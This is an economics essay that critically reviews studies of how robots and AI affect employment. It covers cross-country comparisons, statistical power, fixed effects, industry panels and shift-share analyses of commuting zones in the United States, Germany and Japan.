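Some of the data on robots are unreliable. Until 2000, the International Federation of Robotics included some single-purpose machines in its count for Japan, so the Japanese figures before and after that year are not comparable. Acemoglu and Restrepo excluded Japan and Russia from their analysis of robot adoption because of such changes. They also divided the number of robots in each country by its industrial employment in 1990, so that later job losses could not raise its robot density.

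The error in the original Chinese figure of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers was much larger. The newsletter writer ameliakmichael calculated in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that, since China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, a density of 470 implies only 37 million manufacturing workers. That is close to an official Chinese figure that leaves out private companies and rural employers. China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. The employees alone bring the density down to 167.

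The federation's revised figure of 166 is for 2024, when China had more robots, so the close match with 167 is partly a coincidence. At that density, about 2 million robots imply roughly 120 million workers, so the federation now seems to include the self-employed.

China's density thus moved from well above that of the United States (295 in 2023) to well below it without any change in China's factories. The error may also have affected ITIF's ranking for 2017, which put China 153% above the level its wages would predict. If the federation had undercounted Chinese workers by a similar factor that year, most of this gap would disappear.

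Random errors in recorded robot density make its effect look smaller than it is. If they account for a fifth of the variance in the recorded figures, an effect of −0.05 will appear as −0.04. Errors that are larger in some countries, such as those with many private manufacturers, can bias the estimate in either direction.

### Would a large effect show anyway?

Robots could destroy many jobs and still have too small an effect to stand out when we compare countries' employment rates. In 2014 Germany had 8.7 more robots per thousand industrial workers than the United States. If each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.05 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, this gap would lower Germany's rate by about 0.4 points relative to the American one. A recession or a change in the retirement age can easily have a larger effect. Yet all of Germany's robots together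 would have lowered its employment rate by almost 0.9 points, which is nearly 9,000 jobs for every million adults.

It is possible to estimate how large an effect would have to be for a comparison of countries to detect it. Acemoglu and Restrepo have robot data for 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Robot density in these countries had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures are spread around their average, of 4.86 robots per thousand workers in 2014. Suppose that employment rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to robots. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the result, is then:

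5 / (4.86 × √31) ≈ 0.18 points per robot

Researchers usually want a statistical power of at least 80%, meaning at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual significance test, that requires an effect about 2.8 times as large as the standard error. Each robot per thousand industrial workers would therefore have to lower the employment rate by about 0.5 points, ten times as much as in the illustration.

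These effects can also be expressed as jobs lost per robot. If a country's 1,000 industrial workers are a quarter of its workforce, it has 4,000 jobs. At an employment rate of 60%, it has about 6,700 adults. An effect of 0.05 percentage points per robot then means a loss of about 3 jobs, and an effect of 0.5 points means a loss of about 33. Even if employment rates varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, each robot would have to eliminate about 20 jobs.

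The sceptic is right about effects of that size. If each robot had eliminated 33 jobs, South Korea's robots would have lowered its employment rate by about 10 points. To hide such an effect, k would have to be about 0.23, and Germany's faster ageing would have to raise its employment rate by more than 5 points relative to America's. Several confounders together might do this, but it seems unlikely. The high employment of automated countries is therefore some evidence against enormous losses from the industrial robots of that period, but almost none against a loss or gain of 3 jobs per robot.

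In a small sample, a single country can also strongly affect the result. South Korea aged fastest and added the most robots of any country in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sample, so even with 60 countries they had to check that their results did not depend on it. Someone who cites only South Korea, Germany and Japan cannot check this. Even without any confounders, a researcher would need data from about 3,300 countries to detect a loss of 0.05 points per robot with 80% power.

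## Do larger country datasets and more controls solve the problem?

Most of the comparisons above use a few countries and one or two figures for each. Economists have tried to improve on them by following dozens of countries for many years and controlling for other differences between them. This deals with some confounders, but not those that change at a different pace in each country. The method is also harder to apply to AI because nobody has a long record of how much each country uses it.

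### The case for national data

A country's employment rate already includes the spillovers between its firms and regions. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) uses data on 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Total employment grew in all 19, even though the industries with the fastest productivity growth lost employment relative to other industries. Someone who studied only those industries would expect technology to have reduced total employment.

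National figures also include responses that don't show up in a single factory or town. The central bank may cut interest rates, or wages may adjust until employers hire again. A government deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment needs to know the result after these responses. If data from many countries gave a precise estimate showing that automation had left national employment unchanged, that would be better evidence than any number of factory studies.

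To get from a correlation to such a result, researchers usually start with fixed effects. A country fixed effect removes permanent differences between countries, and a year fixed effect removes whatever happens to every country in the same year. Suppose the employment rate is 75% in a country with many robots and 65% in a country with few. Over ten years, the first country adds more robots and its rate rises to 76%, while the second adds none and its rate rises to 67%. The first country's rate is still much higher, but with fixed effects the researcher compares a rise of 1 point with a rise of 2 points and finds that the country that added robots did worse.

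Fixed effects do not remove a confounder that changes faster in some countries than in others, as ageing does. Adding more countries does not help, as the economist Richard Rogerson explained in commenting on Autor and Salomons' paper. To remove everything specific to one country in one year, a researcher needs a separate effect for every country in every year. If the data contain only one figure per country per year, those effects account for all the variation, leaving none from which to estimate the effect of technology.

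Year effects also remove any effect that technology has on all countries equally. National data include the spillovers within each country, but the regression still estimates a relative effect, this time between countries, so jobs taken from other countries appear as a benefit of automation.

*Exploring the impact of automation on employment during expansions and contractions* (2025) covers 35 OECD countries from 1996 to 2020 and uses country fixed effects and several instruments. In countries with more robots per worker, unemployment rose less when output fell. The study presents this as a challenge to the common belief that automation harms employment.

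The finding concerns recessions, so it is of little use for estimating how many jobs robots eliminate in the long run. The main outcome is the gap between a country's unemployment rate and its smoothed long-run level. If robots permanently raised unemployment, the long-run level would rise too, and the gap would exclude most of the increase. One of the study's proposed mechanisms is even compatible with large job losses. Firms tend to cut routine jobs in recessions, so a country where robots have already replaced many routine workers has fewer such jobs left to cut.

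### Comparing industries within countries

Researchers can avoid the problem that Rogerson described by dividing each country into industries. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) used data on 14 industries, most of them in manufacturing, in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They compared the increase in robots per million hours worked with changes in productivity, prices and employment. Having several industries per country let them remove the effects of anything that affected all of a country's industries equally over the period, such as a national recession or a change in the retirement age.

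Manufacturers may buy robots because their industry is already growing, so Graetz and Michaels also used two instruments. Both describe American industries in 1980, before robots were widespread. One is the share of an industry's hours worked in occupations that robots could later replace. The other is how much of the work was reaching and handling, which are typical tasks for an industrial robot.

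Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour and lowered prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. In an earlier working paper (2015), they also found some evidence that middle-skilled people worked fewer hours.

Comparing industries gives much better evidence than comparing Germany with the United States, but on a narrower question. It removes most of the spillovers that made national data attractive, such as the jobs that cheaper cars create in every other industry.

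Blanas, Gancia and Lee (2019) acknowledge this limit in *Who Is Afraid of Machines?*, writing that their method "can only detect losses relative to other industries", which need not mean that employment fell. They studied 30 industries in 10 countries and measured exposure to robots through trade. A country counts as more exposed if it imports robots from countries whose robot exports to the rest of the world are growing quickly, and an industry does if more of its work is routine. They found that robots reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. In manufacturing, young people and women also lost work, while in services employment rose for every age group.

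Comparisons between industries also have confounders. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran Graetz and Michaels' analysis and found that the results depended on comparing manufacturing with industries that hardly use robots, such as construction and education. Between 1993 and 2007, manufacturing industries added an average of 1.967 robots per million hours worked, while the other industries added 0.084. Car making and teaching differ in so many ways that robots are unlikely to explain the whole difference in how they developed.

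When Bekhtiar and his co-authors looked only at manufacturing, the simplest estimate of robots' effect on productivity almost vanished. In the full sample, low-skilled workers' share of hours fell by 5.7 percentage points more in the industry that added the most robots than in the one that added the fewest. Within manufacturing, the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

Part of the problem is how Graetz and Michaels measured the increase in robots. They ranked industries by the increase and used the rank instead of the number. A move from the 5th percentile to the median therefore counts as much as a move from the median to the 95th percentile, even though the first is a difference of 0.087 robots per million hours and the second is 7.8, almost 90 times as large.

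The instruments also have problems. Each has only one value per industry, so a researcher cannot combine them with industry fixed effects, which would control for other permanent differences between industries. Within manufacturing, industries with more reaching and handling added fewer robots, the reverse of what the instrument requires.

Once Bekhtiar and colleagues accounted for the age of the workforce and changes in women's employment, robots again appeared to raise productivity in manufacturing, though not to reduce the share of low-skilled workers. For 2008 to 2015, they found no significant effects. In a revised version, they made the criticism more mildly, writing that the choice of industries heavily influences the results. They re-examined productivity, prices, wages and skills, but not total employment. Graetz and Michaels' finding on total employment comes from the same comparison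 of industries, though, so it deserves the same caution.

An average effect near zero can also combine gains in some countries with losses in others. In *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment*, Kapetaniou and Pissarides studied 13 countries from 2006 to 2016. They scored each country's capacity for innovation using surveys of executives about scientists, research institutions and company spending on research. In electronics, robots strongly reduced hours worked in low-scoring countries, such as Italy and Spain, and strongly increased them in high-scoring countries, such as Germany and the United States. In transport equipment, which uses the most robots, the effect in high-scoring countries was zero or weakly positive.

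Their explanation is that innovative countries get more output from the same robots, sell more abroad and need more people for research, management and sales. If so, some of the extra jobs in Germany replace jobs in countries that lose export orders, so a forecaster could not apply the German result to the whole world.

### From industries to a whole economy

Autor and Salomons tried to estimate the aggregate effect by adding up the spillovers between industries. They used 28 industries in their 19 countries and measured technological progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. A boom in one country can raise measured productivity there, so they replaced each industry's own productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries.

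They then estimated how productivity growth changed employment through four channels. The figures are in log points per year, which for such small changes are almost the same as percentages:

- In the industry where productivity rises, employment falls by 0.22.
- Industries that buy from more productive suppliers get cheaper inputs, and employment rises by 0.35.
- Industries that sell to more productive customers gain 0.05.
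- Higher national income raises demand for everything, which adds 0.30.

The total is a gain of 0.48 log points a year, or about 18 over the 37 years, even though the industries where productivity rose lost about 8. This is probably the most complete attempt to estimate a national effect from industry data. It shows that a forecaster who counts only the jobs lost where a technology arrives could predict a loss when the total is a gain.

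The gain from higher national income is the least reliable of the four figures. To estimate it, Autor and Salomons related employment in each industry to growth in the rest of the national economy, and found that 1% more output went with about 0.6% more employment. They left out the country and year effects at this step, so the estimate largely reflects employment growing in the same countries and years as output. Lower interest rates would produce the same pattern, and so would population growth, which adds both workers and customers. Autor and Salomons had taken care to avoid this correlation in the rest of the study. Without the income gain, the net gain would be 0.18 a year instead of 0.48.

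Total factor productivity is also a doubtful measure of automation because, like output per worker, it rises for many other reasons. Autor and Salomons say they cannot separate automation from other sources of productivity growth, or tell whether robots and AI affect jobs differently from older technologies. John Haltiwanger, who also commented on the paper, pointed out that measured productivity fell in 45% of the American industries over the whole period. Technology in those industries presumably did not get worse for decades, and he listed measurement error, regulation and the depletion of mines and oil fields among the possible reasons for the decline.

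Rogerson doubted that using other countries' productivity solved the problem of confounders. The method works only if worldwide changes affect every country in the same way, and they often do not. The growth of world trade, for example, may have coincided with rising productivity everywhere but eliminated more jobs in some countries than in others. He concluded that the estimates were essentially "conditional correlations", useful for choosing between explanations but not reliable measures of cause and effect.

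*Innovations and Work* (Lakkineni, 2025), a paper in a student economics journal, repeated the exercise for 12 countries from 1995 to 2020. The net effect on employment was still positive but much smaller. Lakkineni suggests that recent technologies such as AI and robotics may be less favourable to workers than earlier ones. But the paper also allowed more time for productivity growth to affect employment, and added control variables when estimating the gain from higher national income. Those controls considerably reduced the estimated gain, so the smaller total is weak evidence that newer technologies are worse for workers.

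### Searches, vibrancy and exposure

Researchers can at least count robots, but to compare AI across many countries and years they have had to use proxies, few of which measure how much employers use AI.

Guliyev (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and unemployment in high-tech developed countries*, related an index of Google searches about AI to the unemployment rate in 24 countries from 2005 to 2021. Unemployment in one year depends heavily on unemployment the year before, so he included the previous year's rate in the model and used a method that takes earlier values of the variables as instruments. He found that AI reduces unemployment.

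But students, investors and worried employees search for AI, and a firm can automate its call centre without anyone searching. Interest in AI grew in the late 2010s, when unemployment in many rich countries was falling after the financial crisis. Unless the model fully removes that shared trend, searches will appear to reduce unemployment even if AI has no effect. Guliyev also writes that the results validate the "displacement effect" of AI, which is puzzling because displacement by itself would tend to raise unemployment.

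Kuzior, Lopatka and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI vibrancy reshape employment structures and unemployment?*, used a Stanford University index that scores countries on AI research, investment, talent and other factors. In 36 countries between 2017 and 2023, they found that a country's score had no significant short-run effect on unemployment or on the shares of people working in industry and services. The index mostly measures how good a country is at developing AI, so a country whose banks and call centres rely on American software can have a low score and still lose jobs to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment in the OECD*, a master's thesis, found that patents and private investment went with higher employment in 35 countries, but these measures have the same problem.

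An additional control can also make an estimate worse. Kuzior and her co-authors, for example, controlled for the share of people in the labour force when they estimated AI's effect on unemployment. If AI leads some workers to retire early, it changes that share, and holding the share constant removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Controlling for national income has a similar drawback, because AI could create jobs by raising income. Controls help when they account for factors that affect both AI use and employment, but not when AI itself changes those factors.

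An OECD study, *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022), compared occupations in 23 countries between 2012 and 2019. It adapted an AI exposure score built by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They measured how much nine applications of AI, such as image recognition and reading comprehension, had improved between 2010 and 2015. They then asked about 200 online gig workers per application whether it could be used for particular human abilities, and worked out how much each occupation relies on those abilities. The OECD study added data from a survey of adults' skills, so that the same occupation could have different scores in different countries.

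Across all occupations in the study, there was no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth. In occupations where people used computers a lot, employment grew faster with greater exposure. Where computer use was low, there was some evidence that average hours grew more slowly in more exposed occupations. One possible explanation given in the study is that people with good digital skills can use AI to become more productive and move to more valuable tasks. That is plausible, but many office and professional occupations might have grown in the 2010s without AI. The exposure score also does not measure actual adoption, a limitation stated in the study. The data end three years before ChatGPT appeared, so they cover a period when few of these workers could have used a system that writes text or code.

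### A study of 133 countries

*Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* (Paul, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Ashoka University in India, applies exposure scores to far more countries, covering 133 from 2010 to 2024. It uses fixed effects, six economic controls and an instrument. The paper combines most of the improvements that a critic of simple country comparisons might ask for, and it reports enough detail to check whether they work.

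They took a score for each occupation and averaged the scores using the share of each country's workers in each occupation in 2010. Singapore and Luxembourg, with many professionals and office workers, are among the most exposed countries. Burundi and Mozambique, with many farmers, are among the least. The score for each country never changes. The paper therefore asks whether unemployment developed differently in more exposed countries after 2018, when earlier forms of AI were spreading, and after 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived:

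unemployment = β₁ × exposure (from 2018) + β₂ × exposure (from 2022) + controls + country effect + year effect

In the main version, β₁ is −1.82, which means that from 2018 unemployment was 1.82 percentage points lower for each additional unit of exposure than expected from the earlier figures. β₂ is 0.87 and not significantly different from zero. The first term continues after 2022, so the two add up to −0.95, which means unemployment in the last three years was still 0.95 points lower per unit of exposure than before 2018.

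Paul and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second set of occupation scores, which other researchers had designed for language models, and got similar results. This adds little reassurance because the two measures of country exposure have a correlation of 0.99. Office work scores high and farm work scores low on both. Paul and colleagues note that their measure mostly reflects which occupations a country has. It cannot distinguish a country where half of all office workers use AI from one where none do.

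### Unemployment before 2018

Countries with many office workers differ from farming countries in many ways besides AI. The authors therefore tested whether unemployment in the more exposed countries was already following a different trend. They compared average unemployment in 2014–2016 and 2017–2019, and found that unemployment had fallen by 2.17 points more for each unit of exposure. This is larger than the 1.82 points that the paper's main result associates with AI.

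The test is imperfect because 2018 and 2019 fall within the period when AI is supposed to have had its effect. But AI could explain the result only if it had reduced unemployment very quickly. BERT, one of the language models the authors associate with this period, appeared only in late 2018. Unemployment in many rich countries with large office workforces more likely fell because they were recovering from the financial and euro crises.

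Paul and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the abstract and among the paper's limitations. They describe the post-2018 figure as a mixture of existing differences and a modest effect of AI, and say their method cannot separate the two. They still offer two reasons for thinking AI had some effect.

The paper's estimate of the fall in unemployment grows to 2.57 points when it leaves out the pandemic years, 2020 and 2021. The paper argues that this is more than the earlier trend would have produced over six years. That is true only if the earlier fall of 2.17 points took six years, but the two averages behind that figure are centred on 2015 and 2018, three years apart. The same trend would therefore have produced a fall of about 4.3 points over six years. Subtracting that trend would suggest that AI had raised unemployment. The data support that conclusion no better, because there is no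 reason to expect a recovery to continue at the same pace for a decade.

The other reason is that the sign changes after 2022, whereas a continuing trend should have made the second estimate negative too. This counts against a trend that continued unchanged until 2024, but a recovery that was complete by 2022 would also produce a large fall followed by no further fall.

### The readiness index

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons for doing so might also affect employment. To address this, the study used as an instrument the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of how ready each government was for AI in 2024. A valid instrument must affect unemployment only through AI. Yet a government with good digital infrastructure and capable officials can probably also run better job centres and respond better to a recession.

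The paper's figures suggest that the index fails this requirement. Countries with higher readiness scores also had larger falls in unemployment between 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Paul and colleagues got similar estimates when they used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index as an alternative instrument, and they take this as strong evidence that the instruments are valid. But one of the four parts of the IMF index covers human capital and labour market policies, which affect unemployment whether or not anyone uses AI. Instruments with the same fault tend to produce similar errors, so the similar estimates are not strong evidence that either instrument is valid.

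The paper also reports that readiness is closely enough related to exposure to serve as an instrument. Statistical tests can confirm that relationship, but they cannot show that readiness affects unemployment only through exposure. The exposure score depends on a country's occupations in 2010, not on firms' choices, so the instrument addresses a problem that the score mostly does not have. It does not address the real problem, which is that exposed countries differ in other ways. The paper also uses the instrument only for the period after 2022. The estimate of −1.82 has no instrument of its own, so it gains little support from staying much the same when one index replaces the other.

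### How large an effect could the study have missed?

The estimate for the years since 2022 is the one that matters most for current AI. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.90 to 2.64 points of unemployment per unit of exposure. A unit is a very large difference, however. The standard deviation of exposure is about 0.33 units, judging by the authors' own conversion of their main result, so the interval becomes:

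−0.90 × 0.33 ≈ −0.3 points to 2.64 × 0.33 ≈ 0.9 points

Even if the method were sound, one standard deviation more exposure to AI could have lowered unemployment by as much as 0.3 points or raised it by as much as 0.9. (The paper's summary statistics give a slightly smaller standard deviation, 0.305, which would make the upper limit 0.8.) In a labour force of 30 million, 0.9 points is 270,000 people. At the upper limit, the difference between the most and least exposed countries would be more than 4 points. These figures cover only differences between countries, because the year effects remove any rise in unemployment that all countries shared.

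Leaving out the pandemic years widens the interval. The estimate doubles to 1.74, and the upper limit rises to about 4.4, or roughly 1.5 points per standard deviation. The paper says the year effects absorbed the pandemic, but they remove only effects that were the same in every country. Lockdowns and support for employers varied widely between countries, which may be why leaving out two years changes the results so much.

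Paul and colleagues nevertheless argue that a real effect would have shown up. If AI had reduced unemployment after 2022 by half as much as the post-2018 estimate, they write, at least one of their six versions of the analysis would have detected it. Half of 1.82 is 0.91, and the standard error of the post-2022 estimate is 0.895:

0.91 / 0.895 ≈ 1.02

An estimate usually counts as significant only if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the true effect is 1.02 standard errors, the estimate will pass that threshold in the right direction only about 17% of the time, so the study would usually miss the effect. The calculation is the same for an effect that raises unemployment. Even an effect as large as the full 1.82 would have had only a 53% chance of detection.

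The paper's claim is based on the post-2018 estimate, which was significant in every version. But that estimate's standard error is only 0.590, so it is weak evidence about the precision of the other estimate. The six versions also aren't six separate chances to detect the effect, because they all use nearly the same countries and two almost identical measures of exposure. An unlucky sample would affect them all. Even if the versions were independent, each with a 17% chance of detecting the effect, all six would miss it about a third of the time. Elsewhere in the same section, the paper correctly attributes the lack of a significant result to low statistical power.

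More data of the same kind would not help much. The main version has 1,937 observations, but they come from 133 countries with one exposure score each. Another year of data would add 133 observations but no new exposure scores. Detecting an effect of 0.91 with 80% power would require the standard error to fall to about 0.33. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of countries, as it usually does, that would take about 1,000 countries.

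Paul and colleagues tell governments that there is little empirical support for policies that prepare for job losses before they happen, and that the spread of AI has reallocated workers instead of displacing them. Neither claim follows from their estimates, because the estimates cannot separate the effect of AI from earlier trends and do not rule out a substantial rise in unemployment. Their more cautious conclusions are sounder. They call the post-2022 result "indicative rather than conclusive", warn that an effect may still appear, and say that national unemployment rates cannot reveal the short-run effects of language models. They recommend that governments collect payroll records, job advertisements and frequent surveys of workers' tasks, and that researchers study firms, industries and tasks within countries.

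## What do comparisons between local labour markets show?

Paul and colleagues advised researchers to look within countries, and economists who study robots had been doing that for years. Areas of one country share a central bank, a currency and most labour laws, so they differ in fewer ways than Germany and India do. There are also more of them. The mainland United States has 722 commuting zones, whereas the OECD sample discussed earlier has 31 countries.

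The best-known evidence that robots reduce employment comes from comparisons between commuting zones. These comparisons are good evidence of how areas differ, but much weaker evidence of what happens in the country as a whole.

### How the shift-share design works

Because nobody counts the robots in each commuting zone, a shift-share design predicts an area's exposure from its earlier industry mix and the robots that each industry added:

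exposure of an area = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the area's workers × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

Suppose that car makers add 8 robots per thousand workers, food manufacturers add 2 and other employers add none. In a car town, 25% of workers make cars and 5% make food. In a food town, 5% make cars and 15% make food. Their exposure is:

car town: 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1 robots per thousand workers

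food town: 0.05 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.7 robots per thousand workers

If the employment rate then falls by 0.9 percentage points in the car town and 0.2 points in the food town, the car town has lost 0.7 points more and has 1.4 more robots per thousand workers. The estimated effect is −0.5 points for each additional robot per thousand workers. With hundreds of areas, researchers fit a line through all of them and control for other differences.

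The score doesn't depend on what local firms did, which is an advantage. A factory in the car town might buy robots because its orders are booming, or cut jobs because its managers made mistakes, and neither would change the score. But the design fails if something else happened to car makers everywhere. If they also lost customers to foreign rivals, every car town would lose jobs for both reasons, and the estimate would attribute all the job losses to robots.

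### Robots in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this design in *Robots and Jobs* to the years 1990 to 2007, stopping before the Great Recession. They used 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. They adjusted each industry's increase in robots by subtracting those it would have added just by growing. If an industry has 10 robots per thousand workers and its output rises by 20%, it needs about 2 more to keep producing in the same way. If it adds 5, the adjusted increase is about 3.

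The two economists used European adoption as the instrument for American adoption, in three steps:

1. They averaged the increase in robots in each industry across Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their populations were ageing faster. Germany was so far ahead that they left it out.
2. They combined these increases with each commuting zone's industries in 1970, long before most robots arrived, and used the result to predict the zone's exposure to American robots.
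3. They compared the predicted exposure with changes in employment and wages.

Areas whose European-based score was higher by one robot per thousand workers had employment rates 0.45 percentage points lower and 1.15 more American robots per thousand workers. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives the main estimate, that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas. The same increase lowered hourly wages by an estimated 0.77%, also relative to other areas.

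The employment rate here covers only private-sector employees, but adding public employees and the self-employed gave similar results. One weakness is that robot counts for individual American industries begin in 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to scale up the increase from 2004 to 2007 to represent 14 years. When they filled the gap in another way, the estimate was 0.40.

The standard error is 0.09 points. In the earlier calculation for OECD countries, it was 0.18 points per robot per thousand industrial workers, or about 0.7 points per robot per thousand workers of all kinds. Comparing commuting zones is therefore roughly eight times as precise, and can detect an effect that comparing countries would almost certainly miss.

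Exposure to robots varied widely within the United States. Pittsburgh's exposure was about one robot per thousand workers higher than Omaha's, and Detroit's was about nine higher than West Palm Beach's. If each additional robot per thousand workers on the European-based score lowered the employment rate by 0.45 percentage points, Detroit's rate would have fallen by about 4 points relative to West Palm Beach's.

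Most of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, which accounted for 0.16 of the 0.45 points. Construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts buy less from local businesses. No group of occupations in the exposed areas clearly gained jobs.

About three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, and the rest counted as unemployed. Claims for retirement and disability benefits also rose.

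### Trends before 1990

Employment in areas with many car and metal factories might have been falling relative to other areas anyway. A pre-trend test checks whether the areas that later had high exposure were already diverging from the others. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared exposure after 1993 with changes in employment between 1970 and 1990, scaled to the same number of years as the main result. The estimate was 0.006 points per robot, with a standard error of 0.07, so an earlier decline anywhere near 0.45 points is very unlikely.

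That version of the test gives populous areas more weight. Counting every commuting zone equally gives a less reassuring estimate of −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.51 to 0.08, compared with −0.52 for the years after 1990. The test therefore cannot rule out a substantial earlier decline in small, exposed areas. However, when the two economists controlled for each area's change in employment before 1990, the later effect stayed about the same size, at −0.55.

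They also compared each area with itself before and after 2000. Car makers added robots faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s, while shipbuilders and aerospace firms added them more slowly, so exposure grew at different times in different places. They could therefore allow for a separate steady trend in every commuting zone. With those trends included, the estimate was −0.51, so a steady long-term decline is unlikely to explain the result.

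### From the local effect to the national one

The estimate of 0.39 points is a relative effect. It comes from an equation of this form:

change in employment rate = a + b × exposure + other factors

The constant, a, contains everything that changed employment by the same amount in every area. Robots may account for some of that, since cheaper cars and higher profits let people across the country spend more. The comparison leaves out any jobs this spending creates, along with the effects of interest rates and national recessions.

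The data therefore give b but not the part of a that robots caused. If that part were zero, one more robot per thousand workers would lower the national employment rate by 0.39 points. If it were 0.39 points, robots would have no effect on national employment. If it were larger, robots would create jobs nationally even though areas with more robots still did worse than others.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national effect with a model of commuting zones that trade with each other. They assumed that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30% and does the work of three people, and that buyers switch fairly easily between goods from different areas. They chose the remaining values, such as how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, so that the model reproduced the local estimates. In the model, cheaper goods and shared profits offset about half of the local loss, and one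 more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

These figures can also be expressed as jobs per robot. Because many people do not work, one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people:

local effect: 0.0039 / 0.0006 ≈ 6 workers per robot

national effect: 0.0020 / 0.0006 ≈ 3.3 workers per robot

The first division gives 6.5, which the study rounds down to about six. The United States added about 120,000 robots over the period. Multiplying that number by the local effect gives around 750,000 lost jobs, while the model gives 400,000.

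A local estimate can easily be mistaken for a national one. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier draft, begins with a drop of 5.6 workers for each new robot "in a local labor market". Applying that figure to the whole country counts the losses in exposed areas but leaves out the gains that all areas share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the national figure is less certain than the local one. They report that reasonable changes to their assumptions made little difference, but they made those changes within the same model. In that model, no central bank cuts interest rates when employment falls, and employers do not create new tasks for workers displaced by robots. Including either would probably reduce the estimated loss. The model also omits foreign trade, which could increase or reduce the loss.

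The effect may also change with time. When the two economists extended the period to 2014, the local effect on employment shrank to 0.25 points per robot, while the effect on wages grew to 1.1%. They suggest that wages in the affected areas kept falling relative to wages elsewhere until employers hired some people back. Someone who looks only at the employment rate can therefore miss a lasting loss of pay.

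### Criticisms of the design

Much of the criticism of shift-share studies concerns the number of industries they use. *Robots and Jobs* compares 722 commuting zones, but it calculates their exposure to robots from only 19 industries. If the industries that added the most robots also had other problems, including more areas would not separate the effect of robots from the effect of those problems.

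Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that the main alternative explanations do not fit the evidence. Within manufacturing, the industries that added more robots tended to face smaller increases in Chinese imports. The value they added to the economy also grew, which would be odd if they were cutting jobs because demand had fallen. Controls for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and investment in computers barely changed the estimates.

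The estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30% smaller if the analysis does not control for textiles, paper and printing. These industries added few robots but lost many jobs for other reasons, such as imports and digital media, so without the control, areas with few robots look worse than they otherwise would. There is a good case for including the control, but the size of the effect depends partly on judgements about which other industry changes matter.

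Another criticism is that shift-share studies can make their estimates look too precise by treating places with similar industries as separate pieces of evidence. A car town in Michigan and one in Tennessee are far apart, but anything that affects car makers affects both. The economists Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel developed a correction for this. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it and found no systematic difference in their standard errors, which they say is presumably because they had already controlled for the largest industry shocks. Their reply is reasonable, though such corrections work best when a study has many industries and none of them dominates.

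In this study, differences in car employment explain 67% of the variation in robot exposure between commuting zones, and seven of the ten most exposed zones are in Michigan. Critics can therefore ask whether the study measures the effect of robots or the decline of American car towns.

The researchers estimated the effect of robots in car making separately from the effect of robots elsewhere. The estimates were −0.46 points per robot for car making and −0.37 for all other industries, and the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate for other industries has a standard error of 0.12, so it is clearly below zero even without car making. Leaving out the ten most exposed zones made the overall effect larger, at −0.57. Separating out car making is probably the most convincing of the replies, because it directly tests the industry that could most easily have produced a false result.

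Together, the checks make it likely that robots reduced employment in exposed American areas relative to others. They do not reduce the uncertainty about the national effect, because that estimate depends on the model.

### Germany and Japan

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar design for Germany between 1994 and 2014. As in the United States, areas with more exposure to robots lost manufacturing jobs. But business services in those areas grew enough that total employment did not fall relative to other areas. Manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers, many of whom moved to other occupations at the same workplace. The manufacturing jobs disappeared because firms hired fewer young people.

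In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) used changes in robot prices to study robots and jobs in Japan from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots, for example, became cheaper relative to assembly robots, which helped car makers more than manufacturers of electrical machinery. They found that industries and commuting zones where the relevant robots became cheaper gained both robots and jobs.

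These results can differ because total employment depends heavily on what happens outside manufacturing. In the American study, only about a third of the local job losses were in manufacturing. The rest were in construction, shops and other services that lost customers. If manufacturers retrain their welders instead of laying them off, local shops keep their customers, and a similar number of robots can leave total employment unchanged.

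Exports and ageing could also explain part of the difference. German and Japanese manufacturers may have found more buyers abroad when their costs fell, and their robots may have filled vacancies instead of displacing workers.

The Japanese researchers also studied a somewhat different change. In the model in *Robots and Jobs*, robots displace people when they become able to do more tasks, but when they improve at tasks they already do, they displace nobody and employment rises. For example, when welding robots become cheaper, a factory that already uses them can make cars for less and may then hire more people for the remaining work. Japan was already adopting robots by 1978, so falling robot prices may have raised employment in this way more there than in the United States. But cheaper robots can also lead firms to automate more tasks, so this difference probably explains only part of the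 result.

A forecaster who applies the American estimate to another country assumes that its employers, customers and workers would respond as Americans did. The earlier calculation that Germany's robots would have lowered its employment rate by almost 0.9 points rests on this assumption. The German area study gives little support for a loss of that size, but it too measures a relative effect, so it does not prove that the national effect was zero.

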